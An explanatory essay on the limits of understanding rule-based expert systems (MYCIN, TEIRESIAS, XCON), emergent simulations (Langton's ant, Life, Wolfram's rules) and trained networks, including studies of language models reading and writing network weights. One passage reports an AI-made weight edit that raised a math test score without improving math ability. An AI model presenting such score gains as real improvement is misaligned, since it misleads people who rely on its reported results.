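# Understanding and explaining simulated systems whose builders cannot predict them

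## What builders know about systems they write and systems they grow

Computer programs differ in how much of their behaviour a person wrote down. In a rule-based system, the builders write if-then rules, and the program reasons by applying them. Such a program is usually called an expert system when its rules encode a specialist's knowledge. In an emergent simulation, the builders write only local rules for many small parts, such as the cells of a grid or the buyers in a market, and run the program to find out what the whole does. For a trained neural network, the builders write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well on a body of data. The weights then determine how the network behaves.

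When one of these programs goes wrong, somebody has to find the cause, predict what will happen next and fix the fault. They can look for the cause in the code if the system is rule-based, but the code for a simulation or a trained network is often little help because the behaviour in question isn't written anywhere in it. Work on this problem comes from the philosophy of science, the mathematics of simple simulated worlds, and interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that tries to find out what trained networks compute.

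### Three small examples

Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules, ranked by importance, are enough for a player that never loses. One rule might be to fill the empty square in a line that already holds two of your marks. The builder of such a program wrote the behaviour itself, so the rule that applied explains why the program took a corner. Working expert systems such as the medical program MYCIN have far more rules, but a person still wrote each one about the behaviour of interest.

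Langton's ant is a simulation with a short program. The ant stands on an endless grid of white and black squares. It turns 90° to the right on a white square and 90° to the left on a black one, then flips the colour of the square and moves forward one square. According to *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017), an ant started on an all-white grid makes simple and often symmetric patterns for a few hundred steps, then wanders in an apparently random way until about step 10,000. After that it builds a diagonal strip known as the highway, repeating the same movements every 104 steps, two rows and two columns further on. The builder wrote the micro-rule, which governs a single step. Nobody could find the highway, which is a macro-behaviour (a pattern of the whole), or the number 104 by reading the program.

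*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, followed by two layers of 32 units and ten outputs, which makes roughly 26,000 weights. After training on 60,000 images, it classifies 96.7% of new ones correctly. Its builders chose the layout, the procedure for adjusting the weights and the measure of error, but they wrote nothing about what distinguishes a 4 from a 9. The gap between what builders write and what training produces widens in larger networks. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and that after training it has millions of weights. Teachers can get students to understand the code, but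 when asked how the network tells a cat from a dog, they can only point to the weights.

### Two sources of surprise

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could originate nothing. Alan Turing (1950) considered a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had guessed at what they would do or calculated it carelessly. He then attributed the objection to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

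The ant is a counterexample to this assumption. Someone who knows its two rules could in principle work out where it will be at step 9,000, but in practice has no idea. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that even a mathematician who had never seen the ant run could say nothing about its long-run path without simulating it step by step. (Mark Bedau's term "weak emergence" and Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility" are attempts to make this precise.) The author knows the rules, and the rules are correct, but the derivation is so long that the result is still a surprise.

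Later in the same paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. A longer calculation from the teacher's own rules would not remove the teacher's ignorance, because the teacher did not write the rules that now produce the pupil's behaviour.

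This surprise differs from that of the ant's highway, even though somebody wrote the training procedure and the final weights follow from it and the data as strictly as the highway follows from the ant's rules. Turing asked how a learning machine's rules can change if they already describe how it will react to every possible history. He answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which are valid temporarily, and drew a parallel with the United States Constitution. Something similar holds for trained networks. The ant's rule applies at every step, so a reader can check any step against it. The training procedure stops when training ends, and from then on the weights determine the network's output. A network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still call a 9 a 4, and there is no written rule about 9s to check that answer against.

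Goworek and colleagues have evidence that a rule can remain readable when it is expressed as thousands of weights. They studied networks that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had produced by writing out the weights directly, with no training and no tools. One network plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four compute the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The researchers gave the weights and the game's rules to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, told them not to run the network, and asked each for an equivalent program in ordinary code. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The study was a three-day sprint with few runs, and one of the two models had written the network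 it was interpreting. Still, exact agreement on that many states is unlikely to be luck, and it suggests that a network is readable when its weights were written from a readable plan.

The same researchers also found a limit to this. Astra's hand-written digit networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, against 96.7% for the trained network. Even a crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit got 82.0%. A short program can play Breakout (track the ball, move under it), but nobody has a similar one for recognizing handwriting. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument about the board game Go, saying that any small set of rules for playing it well leaves out much that would improve play. They argue that much of what a successful network contains comes from the data, and that the world that supplied the data cannot be summarized in a page. People tend to train networks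 on tasks for which they could not have written the rules, so it would be surprising if those rules turned out to be short.

### Four things people mean by "understanding"

Someone who claims to understand a system may mean that they know its parts, can predict what it will do, can explain why it did something, or can repair it. These are easy to treat as one ability with the tic-tac-toe player, where they come together, but with the ant and the trained networks a person can have some of them without the others.

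Before step 10,000, an observer of the ant knows every part of the system but can predict nothing without running the program. Once the ant is on the highway, prediction is trivial, because another 104,000 steps will carry it 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns further. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out that, if the highway always appears, one can settle any question about a start with finitely many black squares by running the ant until it reaches the highway and extrapolating from there. No one has yet explained why the highway appears. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that it seems to appear in every simulation from a finite start, mostly after 1,000 to 100,000 steps when there is just one black square within three cells of the ant. Mathematicians have proved a weaker result, that the ant never stays within a bounded region. *Sideways on the highways* (2025) reports little progress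 towards proving or disproving that the ant must end on the highway.

The prediction that Langton's ant will build a highway has never failed, so the lack of an explanation may not matter much for this ant. But researchers also study generalised ants, which follow other turning rules, and under some of those rules there are finite starting patterns from which the ant never builds a highway. If our only evidence is that Langton's ant has always built one, we have no grounds for predicting what a slightly different ant would do.

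Builders can make a weaker kind of forecast about the digit network. From its test score, they can expect it to get about 97 of the next 100 similar digits right, but the score doesn't show which ones it will miss. Turing's teacher is in roughly the same position.

Knowing every part of a system does not guarantee a correct explanation of it either. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and with no means of running them. The model did well on local arithmetic, and it correctly inferred from stored statistics that the training of one network had stopped after about three updates. It was much worse at explaining what the networks were for. It described a network that sorts satellite photographs into six types of land cover with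 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal pictures from CIFAR-10, a well-known public dataset. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a real CIFAR-10 network, the model still found the split between vehicles and animals, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it had assigned the names in their usual order. These are mostly single runs with one model, and they show little about what a reader with tools could do.

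Engineers can repair a system without being able to explain it. They routinely plot histograms of a network's internal activity to see whether learning has stalled, and then adjust the training settings. Lillicrap and Kording observe that this fixes the training but gives no insight into what the finished network computes. More recently, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported, as Ahmed describes, that Astra had raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Goworek and colleagues cite a later analysis by an outside critic, according to which the edit stopped the model from looping but did not improve its mathematics. On that analysis, the edit did raise the score, but anyone who thought it had repaired the model's mathematical ability would have been wrong.

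A model can also explain a system it lacks the skill to build. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, produced a Breakout network that scored only 14 points, but Sol translated Astra's far stronger network into a program that matched that network in every state tested.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science call these failures of access "epistemic opacity", a term Paul Humphreys brought into the study of simulation. In a 2004 book, he called the path from a simulation's first state to its last opaque because most of its steps cannot be directly inspected and checked. Humphreys (2009) gave a general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible.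 Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Both definitions make opacity relative to someone. Turing gave an example of this with a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. The program is more opaque to a stranger, who has only the replies, than to its author, who has the instructions. San Pedro builds on this relativity in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. Opacity comes in degrees because a person can learn more about a process over time, and two people can know different amounts about it at the same moment. Essential opacity limits how far a given agent can reduce it.

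The weak point in Humphreys's definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant". *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) raises a dilemma about which elements of a simulation count as relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the model at a given date, there are few of them and a scientist can know them, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are as small as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed calling a computation opaque when nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result. Beisbart replies that this only restates the familiar engineering problem of verification, which means checking that the program does what its author meant.

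Beisbart's main argument is a thought experiment about a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see which earlier values were the reason for a later one, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. The simulation is not opaque to her by Humphreys's standard, yet she does not understand why it produced its result. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a matter of degree. The use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose, and a method is as opaque as its typical uses.

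The ant shows how the two accounts differ. At ten seconds a step, a person with squared paper could follow it to the highway in about 28 hours, so it is not essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. But they would end up in Susan's position, having checked every step without knowing why the highway appears.

Beisbart's example is a British climate model that projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Knowing why is fairly easy, because one can cite the starting state, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them properly. Understanding why would require saying how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which change would give 0.32 metres instead, and scientists find this extremely difficult. Anyone repairing a model also has to answer the second question. Scientists can change the model and run it again, but Beisbart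 argues that reruns take a great deal of computing time and that the experience they give mostly supports qualitative guesses.

That answer suits a climate model better than it suits the ant, which any laptop can rerun almost instantly. If what matters is how much computing a rerun takes, the ant should count as nearly transparent, and that seems wrong. Beisbart considers another reply, that further runs are the machine's work and should not count towards what the human understands, but he leaves open whether it is adequate. For cases like the ant, this second reply looks better, because a thousand reruns would show what happens in those cases without making the highway any less puzzling.

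Beisbart also leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but his analysis gives a reason to expect that it often is. He distinguishes explanations in terms of the hardware, the computations, and what the model represents, and argues that people can realistically know only the last. A climate model has that kind of explanation because its builders wrote equations about oceans and air. The hand-written Breakout network has one too, since its units stand for the ball's direction and landing place. Nobody wrote anything like that for the trained digit network. When it mistakes a 9 for a 4, people can point to the circuits and the arithmetic, but they have no explanation in terms of strokes and loops until someone finds one.

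## Tracing and debugging a rule-based system

In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on serious bacterial infections. After the physician answered its questions about a patient, it listed the organisms that were probably responsible and recommended drugs. Most of its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the builders had worked out with specialists. Rule 9, for example, concludes that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (does not hold a certain laboratory dye). This conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) defines this factor as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true.

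MYCIN works backwards from a goal. If the goal is to identify an organism, it tries the rules that conclude something about identity. Each condition in those rules becomes a new goal, which the program settles by trying more rules or prompting the physician for the answer. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, Rule 3 required the organism's category. Rule 37 could supply the category, but it required knowing whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule concludes anything about where an infection was caught, so the program prompted the physician for the answer.

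As it works, MYCIN builds a record called the history tree. For each goal, the tree records the question asked of the user, the rules tried, and why any of them failed. The physician can read this inference trace with two commands. WHY moves up the tree from the current question to the rule that uses the answer and the goal that rule serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it. When a user asked how the program had established that an organism was gram-negative, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the user had answered.

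*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives a longer example of a user moving up MYCIN's chain of reasoning. At question 23, MYCIN asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The user types WHY three times before answering.

- The first reply is that the answer will help to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed.
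- The second reply is that immunosuppression bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen the immune system. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
- The third reply reaches the diagnosis. The program has already established that the infection is meningitis, that it is bacterial and that there is only circumstantial evidence about the organism. By Rule 543, the steroids rule, a patient in this position who is receiving corticosteroids may be infected with *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

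The physician then answers no. Later, the physician asks whether MYCIN considered steroids, and it traces the matter back through Rule 395 to question 23. Because of the "no" answer, MYCIN had ruled out steroids with full certainty and never asked about them. If the physician had said no without having steroids in mind, the steroids rule would have failed when it should have applied. Someone who suspected this could find the problem in a few commands.

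### Finding and repairing a fault

Randall Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS so that medical experts could correct MYCIN without a programmer. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), he demonstrates it by deleting a rule, then playing the expert and tracking down the resulting fault.

Debugging starts when the system reaches a wrong conclusion. In one case, MYCIN attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. Davis replied that the list should include *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* but not *Pseudomonas*.

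The next step is to work backward through the trace. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. It gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is not known. Davis judged the rule correct but said that the category condition should have failed, because the program should have identified the organism as a member of the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have established that category and marked the condition that had failed in each. Rule 50 applies only to infections caught in hospital, and Rule 116 only when the gram stain is unknown. Davis judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.

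The expert works backward through the rules. At each one, either the rule is wrong or one of its conditions should have come out differently, in which case the expert goes back another step. If every rule is right and none of them applies, a rule is missing.

Davis typed in the missing rule, which became Rule 383. Under this rule, if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the category is *Enterobacteriaceae*. TEIRESIAS turned his English into code, then translated the code back into English for his approval. Its first attempt wrongly added a condition that the patient caught the infection in hospital. This patient had not, so if Davis had accepted the translation, the new rule would have failed on the case it was meant to fix.

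Before adding a rule, the maintainer has to check it against the rest of the rule set. TEIRESIAS tested whether the new rule's conditions contradicted each other and compared the rule with a statistical summary of existing rules on the same subject. Most rules about an organism's category that mention the infection and the culture site also mention where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding that condition, and Davis accepted. It also suggested adding a conclusion about the organism's identity, which most such rules include, but Davis declined. This kind of check finds unusual rules, but an expert still has to decide whether they are wrong. The check also can't find a gap that all the existing rules share.

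Finally, TEIRESIAS reran the consultation, and the one new rule corrected three errors. *Pseudomonas* disappeared, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appeared, because another rule that depended on the category could now apply.

The published session reruns only this one patient, which is not enough. Rule 184 works only while the category is unknown, and Rule 383 makes it known for some patients. Rule 383 can therefore switch off Rule 184 for any of them, including those for whom *Pseudomonas* was the right answer. Davis notes that rerunning a consultation usually takes less work than calculating what a new rule will change in it. The safe practice is therefore to keep old cases with agreed answers and rerun all of them after each edit.

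The method used in TEIRESIAS also assumes that the fault is in the rules and that the inference engine, the part of the program that applies them, is correct. An expert who rejects a conclusion but can't find a bad step can report this, which Davis treats as a last resort that may indicate a bug in the engine.

### What the trace leaves out

MYCIN's trace is faithful by construction, because the program records each rule as it applies it and prints an English translation of the code it ran. A language model's account of its own reasoning has no such guarantee. However, Scott and colleagues wrote what they knew about MYCIN's inference engine by hand into the routines that answer questions, and gave the program no way to read the engine itself. If somebody later changed the engine without updating those routines, MYCIN would still print the right rules, but it could give a false account of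 why it had not tried some other rule.

A faithful trace can still be a poor explanation, as Clancey discovered when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contains neither fact. If a student asked why a child should not have tetracycline, the program could only repeat the rule. A physician who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection could kill the child.

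Clancey found that the specialists often did not have these reasons in mind. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, many could not, or took so long that the justification clearly played no part in their normal thinking. Clancey also reports that the certainty factors, which look like probabilities, generally reflect both how likely a disease is and how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A factor of 0.4 may mean that an organism is fairly likely, or that it is less likely but dangerous to miss, and the trace doesn't distinguish the two.

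In MYCIN, the order of a rule's conditions determines which goal the program pursues first, although in logic the order of statements joined by "and" makes no difference. Rule 535, which links alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis, checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so the program never asks whether a small child drinks. The rule's opening conditions test whether the infection is meningitis and then whether it is bacterial. Across the whole rule set, this ordering makes the program decide whether there is an infection, then what kind, and only then which bacteria to treat. This is a sensible plan of diagnosis, but nobody had written it down as a plan, so Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing a tree of the goals.

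Other features of the order are arbitrary. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people happened to enter them. It considers alcoholism before steroids, for example, only because the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroid rule is number 543. The trace records deliberate and arbitrary ordering in the same way, so a reader can't tell them apart.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategic knowledge is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. Structural knowledge is the classification of diseases and symptoms that the plan refers to. Support knowledge justifies an individual rule. For the steroids rule, the strategy is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes. The structure classifies steroid use as one way of being a compromised host, and compromised hosts as patients who may have unusual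 organisms. The support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.

MYCIN diagnosed well without any of this, so the omissions mattered little in routine cases, but they did matter when something new happened. Clancey recalls an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but that freak winds had carried to these patients. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but MYCIN's rules could not produce the diagnosis. The omissions also made the program harder to change. Clancey's group rebuilt it as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy in separate general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them". To do this, they needed many hours with the people who had written the old rules to find out what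 those rules were for.

### Recording the reasons

Storing a reason with each rule would help, but it is hard to know how much detail to store. Clancey points out that an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, tried to fit the detail to the user. Their prototype held a chain of eight concepts leading from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, each with scores for complexity and importance. The program told a user who claimed an expertise of 3 out of 10 that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine.

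Where a step was too fine to break down further, the builders attached a short written justification to the rule. But such a note can be wrong without affecting the program's answers. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but the association still holds and the story still helps students remember it.

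William Swartout's XPLAIN avoided this problem. As Wallis and Shortliffe describe it, an expert supplied facts and principles about digitalis, a heart drug, and a "writer" program used them to construct a second program that gave advice on doses. The writer recorded its decisions, and the system drew its explanations from that record. XPLAIN therefore justified each step in the advice program with the reason that had produced it, which makes the justification faithful in the same way as MYCIN's trace. But XPLAIN could not justify the facts and principles themselves, so an error in them would appear in both the advice and the explanation.

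In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), ten years after his study, Clancey wrote that his three-part framework still held up but that he had misunderstood what a justification is. He had thought of support knowledge as objective proof that a rule was correct. He now preferred the term "design rationale", meaning a record of what had gone wrong when the previous version was used and why the new one was better. He also rejected the idea that experts have finished knowledge in their heads that engineers only have to copy out. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought a better label would have named the three doctors whose knowledge the team had tried to represent.

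TEIRESIAS already collected something close to a design rationale by requiring the expert to say why he had added a rule. In his entry for Rule 383, Davis wrote that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category and that this had let Rule 184 go wrong. The entry contains no medicine and would teach a student little, but it would give a maintainer exactly what they needed to decide whether Rule 383 was safe to delete.

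### What happens when the rule set grows

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a rule-based system to check customers' orders, add any missing parts and draw diagrams showing where each part should go. McDermott (1980) describes the first version in *R1*. It had 480 rules and a database of about 420 components. He reports that refining and extending such a system was "quite easy".

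The production version, called XCON, grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder and harder to change, and Digital was developing a new rule language, RIME, in which to write its successor. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993), an account from AT&T, adds that the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and that Digital had to divide the rules into modules so that people could specialise.

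Part of the difficulty was that Digital kept changing its products, but the way the rules interacted probably made it worse. In R1, several rules could apply at almost every step, and when two competed, the program chose the one that matched more facts about the current situation. An author can therefore handle an exception by adding a more specific rule, but the new rule can also displace an old one that nobody has edited. With 480 rules, about 115,000 pairs might interact in this way, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million might. Most of these pairs never compete, but a maintainer has to know which ones do.

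The trace is still accurate. For any one order, XCON's maintainers could in principle look up which rules had fired, just as MYCIN's users could. But they found it difficult to predict how a change would affect all the other orders. This is close to Beisbart's distinction between knowing why a result arose and understanding what would have changed it, and it appears here in a program in which people wrote every rule.

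### Is written software transparent in principle?

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that nobody can know how errors are distributed in a program of ordinary size, because it has too many paths to test. A program branches wherever it does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't, and each two-way branch can double the number of paths. A program of *M* lines with a branch every *N* lines therefore has 2^(*M*/*N*) paths. Symons and Horner estimate that typical software has one branch for every ten lines, which gives a 1,000-line program 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing one path per second would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe, which is about 10^17 seconds. Testing a billion paths per second would still take about 10,000 times that age. Scientific programs commonly run to 50,000 lines or more.

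They put the practical limit at about 300 lines, which they say gives roughly 10^8 paths. The correct figure for 300 lines is 2^30, or about 1.07 billion paths, which would take 34 years at one path per second. A program with 10^8 paths has about 266 lines. The correction doesn't affect the argument.

Symons and Horner also consider whether testers could avoid checking every path. They argue that automated testing doesn't remove the problem, because the testing program is itself software that somebody has to test. They accept that some paths don't matter, such as those an airbag controller would follow at over 300 miles per hour, but insist that we know nothing about what the software does on the paths we skip. They also claim that we can't use ordinary statistics to infer what it does there, because branching violates the conditions for using them.

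That last claim seems too strong. Suppose Digital had drawn 3,000 of its orders at random and found that XCON configured all of them correctly. It could then have been 95% confident that XCON failed on fewer than about one in 1,000 orders of that kind, however many branches the program had. But Digital could not have learned from the sample which orders would fail, or what would happen once the products changed. Symons and Horner's argument is stronger on these questions, which were the ones that mattered to Digital because half the rules changed every year.

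A program can have a large number of paths and still be easy to understand. A program that checks 100 boxes on a form, each independently of the others, has 2^100 paths, but anyone can read it one check at a time. Testers rely on this kind of independence. A guide from NIST (1996), the US standards agency, describes structured testing, in which the number of tests grows in proportion to the program's complexity. Under the guide's measure of complexity, a program with 100 two-way branches needs 101 tests. These tests can miss errors that depend on a particular combination of branches, so they are less useful when the parts of the program strongly affect one another.

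The paper *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* argues that computer simulations are opaque because their developers fail to follow good engineering practice. It disagrees with philosophers who attribute this opacity to human limitations. Early shortcuts create "technical debt", the extra work that later developers must do to understand or change the program.

Good design could make a program far easier to test. If the 1,000-line program consists of ten modules of 100 lines, each module has only 2^10, or 1,024, paths, and a tester checking one path per second could cover all ten in under three hours. This works only if the modules affect each other solely through correctly specified inputs and outputs. MYCIN did not meet that condition, because adding a rule about category could disable a rule about *Pseudomonas*. Digital responded to XCON's growth by imposing more of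 this kind of structure, and Clancey's long sessions with the people who wrote MYCIN look very much like work to clear technical debt. The engineering explanation therefore accounts for much of the trouble with rule-based systems, although keeping thousands of changing rules in good order takes a lot of work even for people who know how to do it.

Technical debt and untested paths do not explain opacity in general. Langton's ant has no technical debt, and anyone can test both paths through its rule in a minute without learning that the ant will eventually build a repeating pattern called a highway.

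## Predicting a simulation without running it

Langton's ant is easy to predict once it has reached its highway, but nobody knows how to predict its earlier path without running the simulation. Many simulations are likewise easy to predict in some respects and hard in others, and anyone who has to predict one needs a way to tell which is which. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a good place to start.

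Life runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, all the cells update at the same time. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise it dies.

### The glider and the R pentomino

The glider is a pattern of five live cells. If you apply the rule four times, the same shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. The rule is the same everywhere and at every step, so the next four steps must have the same effect. After four million steps, the glider will be a million cells away if it meets nothing on the way. This prediction takes four steps of simulation and one short argument. It also describes a moving object instead of cells, which is why the philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life to ask when a pattern is real.

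The R pentomino also has five live cells, but it spreads irregularly, throwing off gliders and leaving debris. Some Life patterns grow forever, such as glider guns, which emit a new glider at regular intervals. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers whether the R pentomino also grows forever, and says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run it. Citing a 1985 book by William Poundstone, he reports that the pattern settles after 1,103 steps and that what remains fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from the gliders that have escaped.

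Bedau classes the fact that the R pentomino stops growing as weakly emergent. He defines a macro-behaviour as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the micro-rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the micro-rule repeatedly. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside or happens by chance.

Bedau intends "only" to hold for everyone. Even a being with unlimited calculating power would have to simulate the R pentomino, though it would do so faster than we do. Weak emergence therefore differs from Humphreys's epistemic opacity, which is relative to a particular person at a particular time.

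Bedau admits he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate has no derivation shorter than simulation, but he thinks claims of weak emergence can have strong empirical support without one. In this case, people have studied Life closely for decades and nobody has found a shortcut. That is reasonable evidence, though a clever argument could still prove the claim wrong.

Bedau also shows that people can discover laws about weakly emergent behaviour. Suppose that we scatter live cells at random and ask whether a glider will appear within 100 steps and survive for at least 12. For most starting patterns, nobody can tell without running them. But if we run many random patterns and count, we can estimate the probability *k* that a new one will produce a glider. The result is a prediction about the whole class of random starts, and it can be accurate even if we can't predict any one of them. (Scaling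 laws, which forecast a trained network's average error, are also of this kind.)

### Wolfram's 256 rules

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility comes from his work on even simpler systems. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule must give a result for each of them, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. If black is 1 and white is 0, the eight results make up a binary number, and this gives the rule its name. Five of the rules come up below:

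| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes, largely by how they look when they run. Class 1 rules settle into a uniform state, and class 2 rules into repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules look random. Class 4 rules produce small structures that move and collide against a regular background. He hypothesized that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) quotes his claim that predicting such a system takes at least as much computation as the system performs.

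A random appearance is poor evidence that a rule is irreducible. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example of a class 3 rule is rule 90, which has a shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Over two steps, the cell's original colour enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the result depends only on the cells two places to the left and right. The same cancellation happens over four steps, eight steps, and every further doubling. After 1,024 steps, a cell is therefore black if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black. Simulating the same result step by step takes 1,048,576 cell updates.

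### What universality proves

Rule 110 is a better candidate for irreducibility. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row. Life is universal too. Conway proved that glider guns and "eaters", which destroy gliders, can work together as the logic gates of a computer.

Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The same limit applies to universal systems such as Life and rule 110. No procedure can tell, for every starting pattern in either system, whether the pattern will eventually settle, and neither better technology nor more cleverness can change that.

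Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every case, and still allows many that each work for a large class of cases. The argument about the glider is one of these, and Conway's proof does not weaken it.

The theorem also doesn't show that any particular pattern is unpredictable. For example, a program that just prints "yes" correctly answers whether the R pentomino settles. Nor does the theorem rule out shortcuts over a fixed period, because the halting problem concerns what happens *eventually*. Anyone with enough time can find the state of rule 110 at step one million by running it for a million steps, and the theorem doesn't directly settle whether there is a quicker way. People who use simulations usually want to know what happens from a particular starting state over a limited time, so the theorem leaves most of their questions open.

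### Three ways to count bacteria

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers whether irreducibility could rule out more if we defined it by the amount of computation a prediction needs. His example is a colony that starts with one bacterium. Every bacterium divides in two each generation and none dies, and the task is to predict how many there are after *n* generations.

- Algorithm A follows each bacterium and adds one to the total whenever one divides. It performs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 additions.
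- Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes *n* steps.
- Algorithm C calculates 2^*n* directly. By repeated squaring, it needs a number of multiplications that grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

After 20 generations there are 1,048,576 bacteria. Algorithm A needs 1,048,575 additions to calculate this number, and B needs 20 doublings. C can do it in five multiplications, by computing 2^2, 2^4, 2^5, 2^10 and 2^20.

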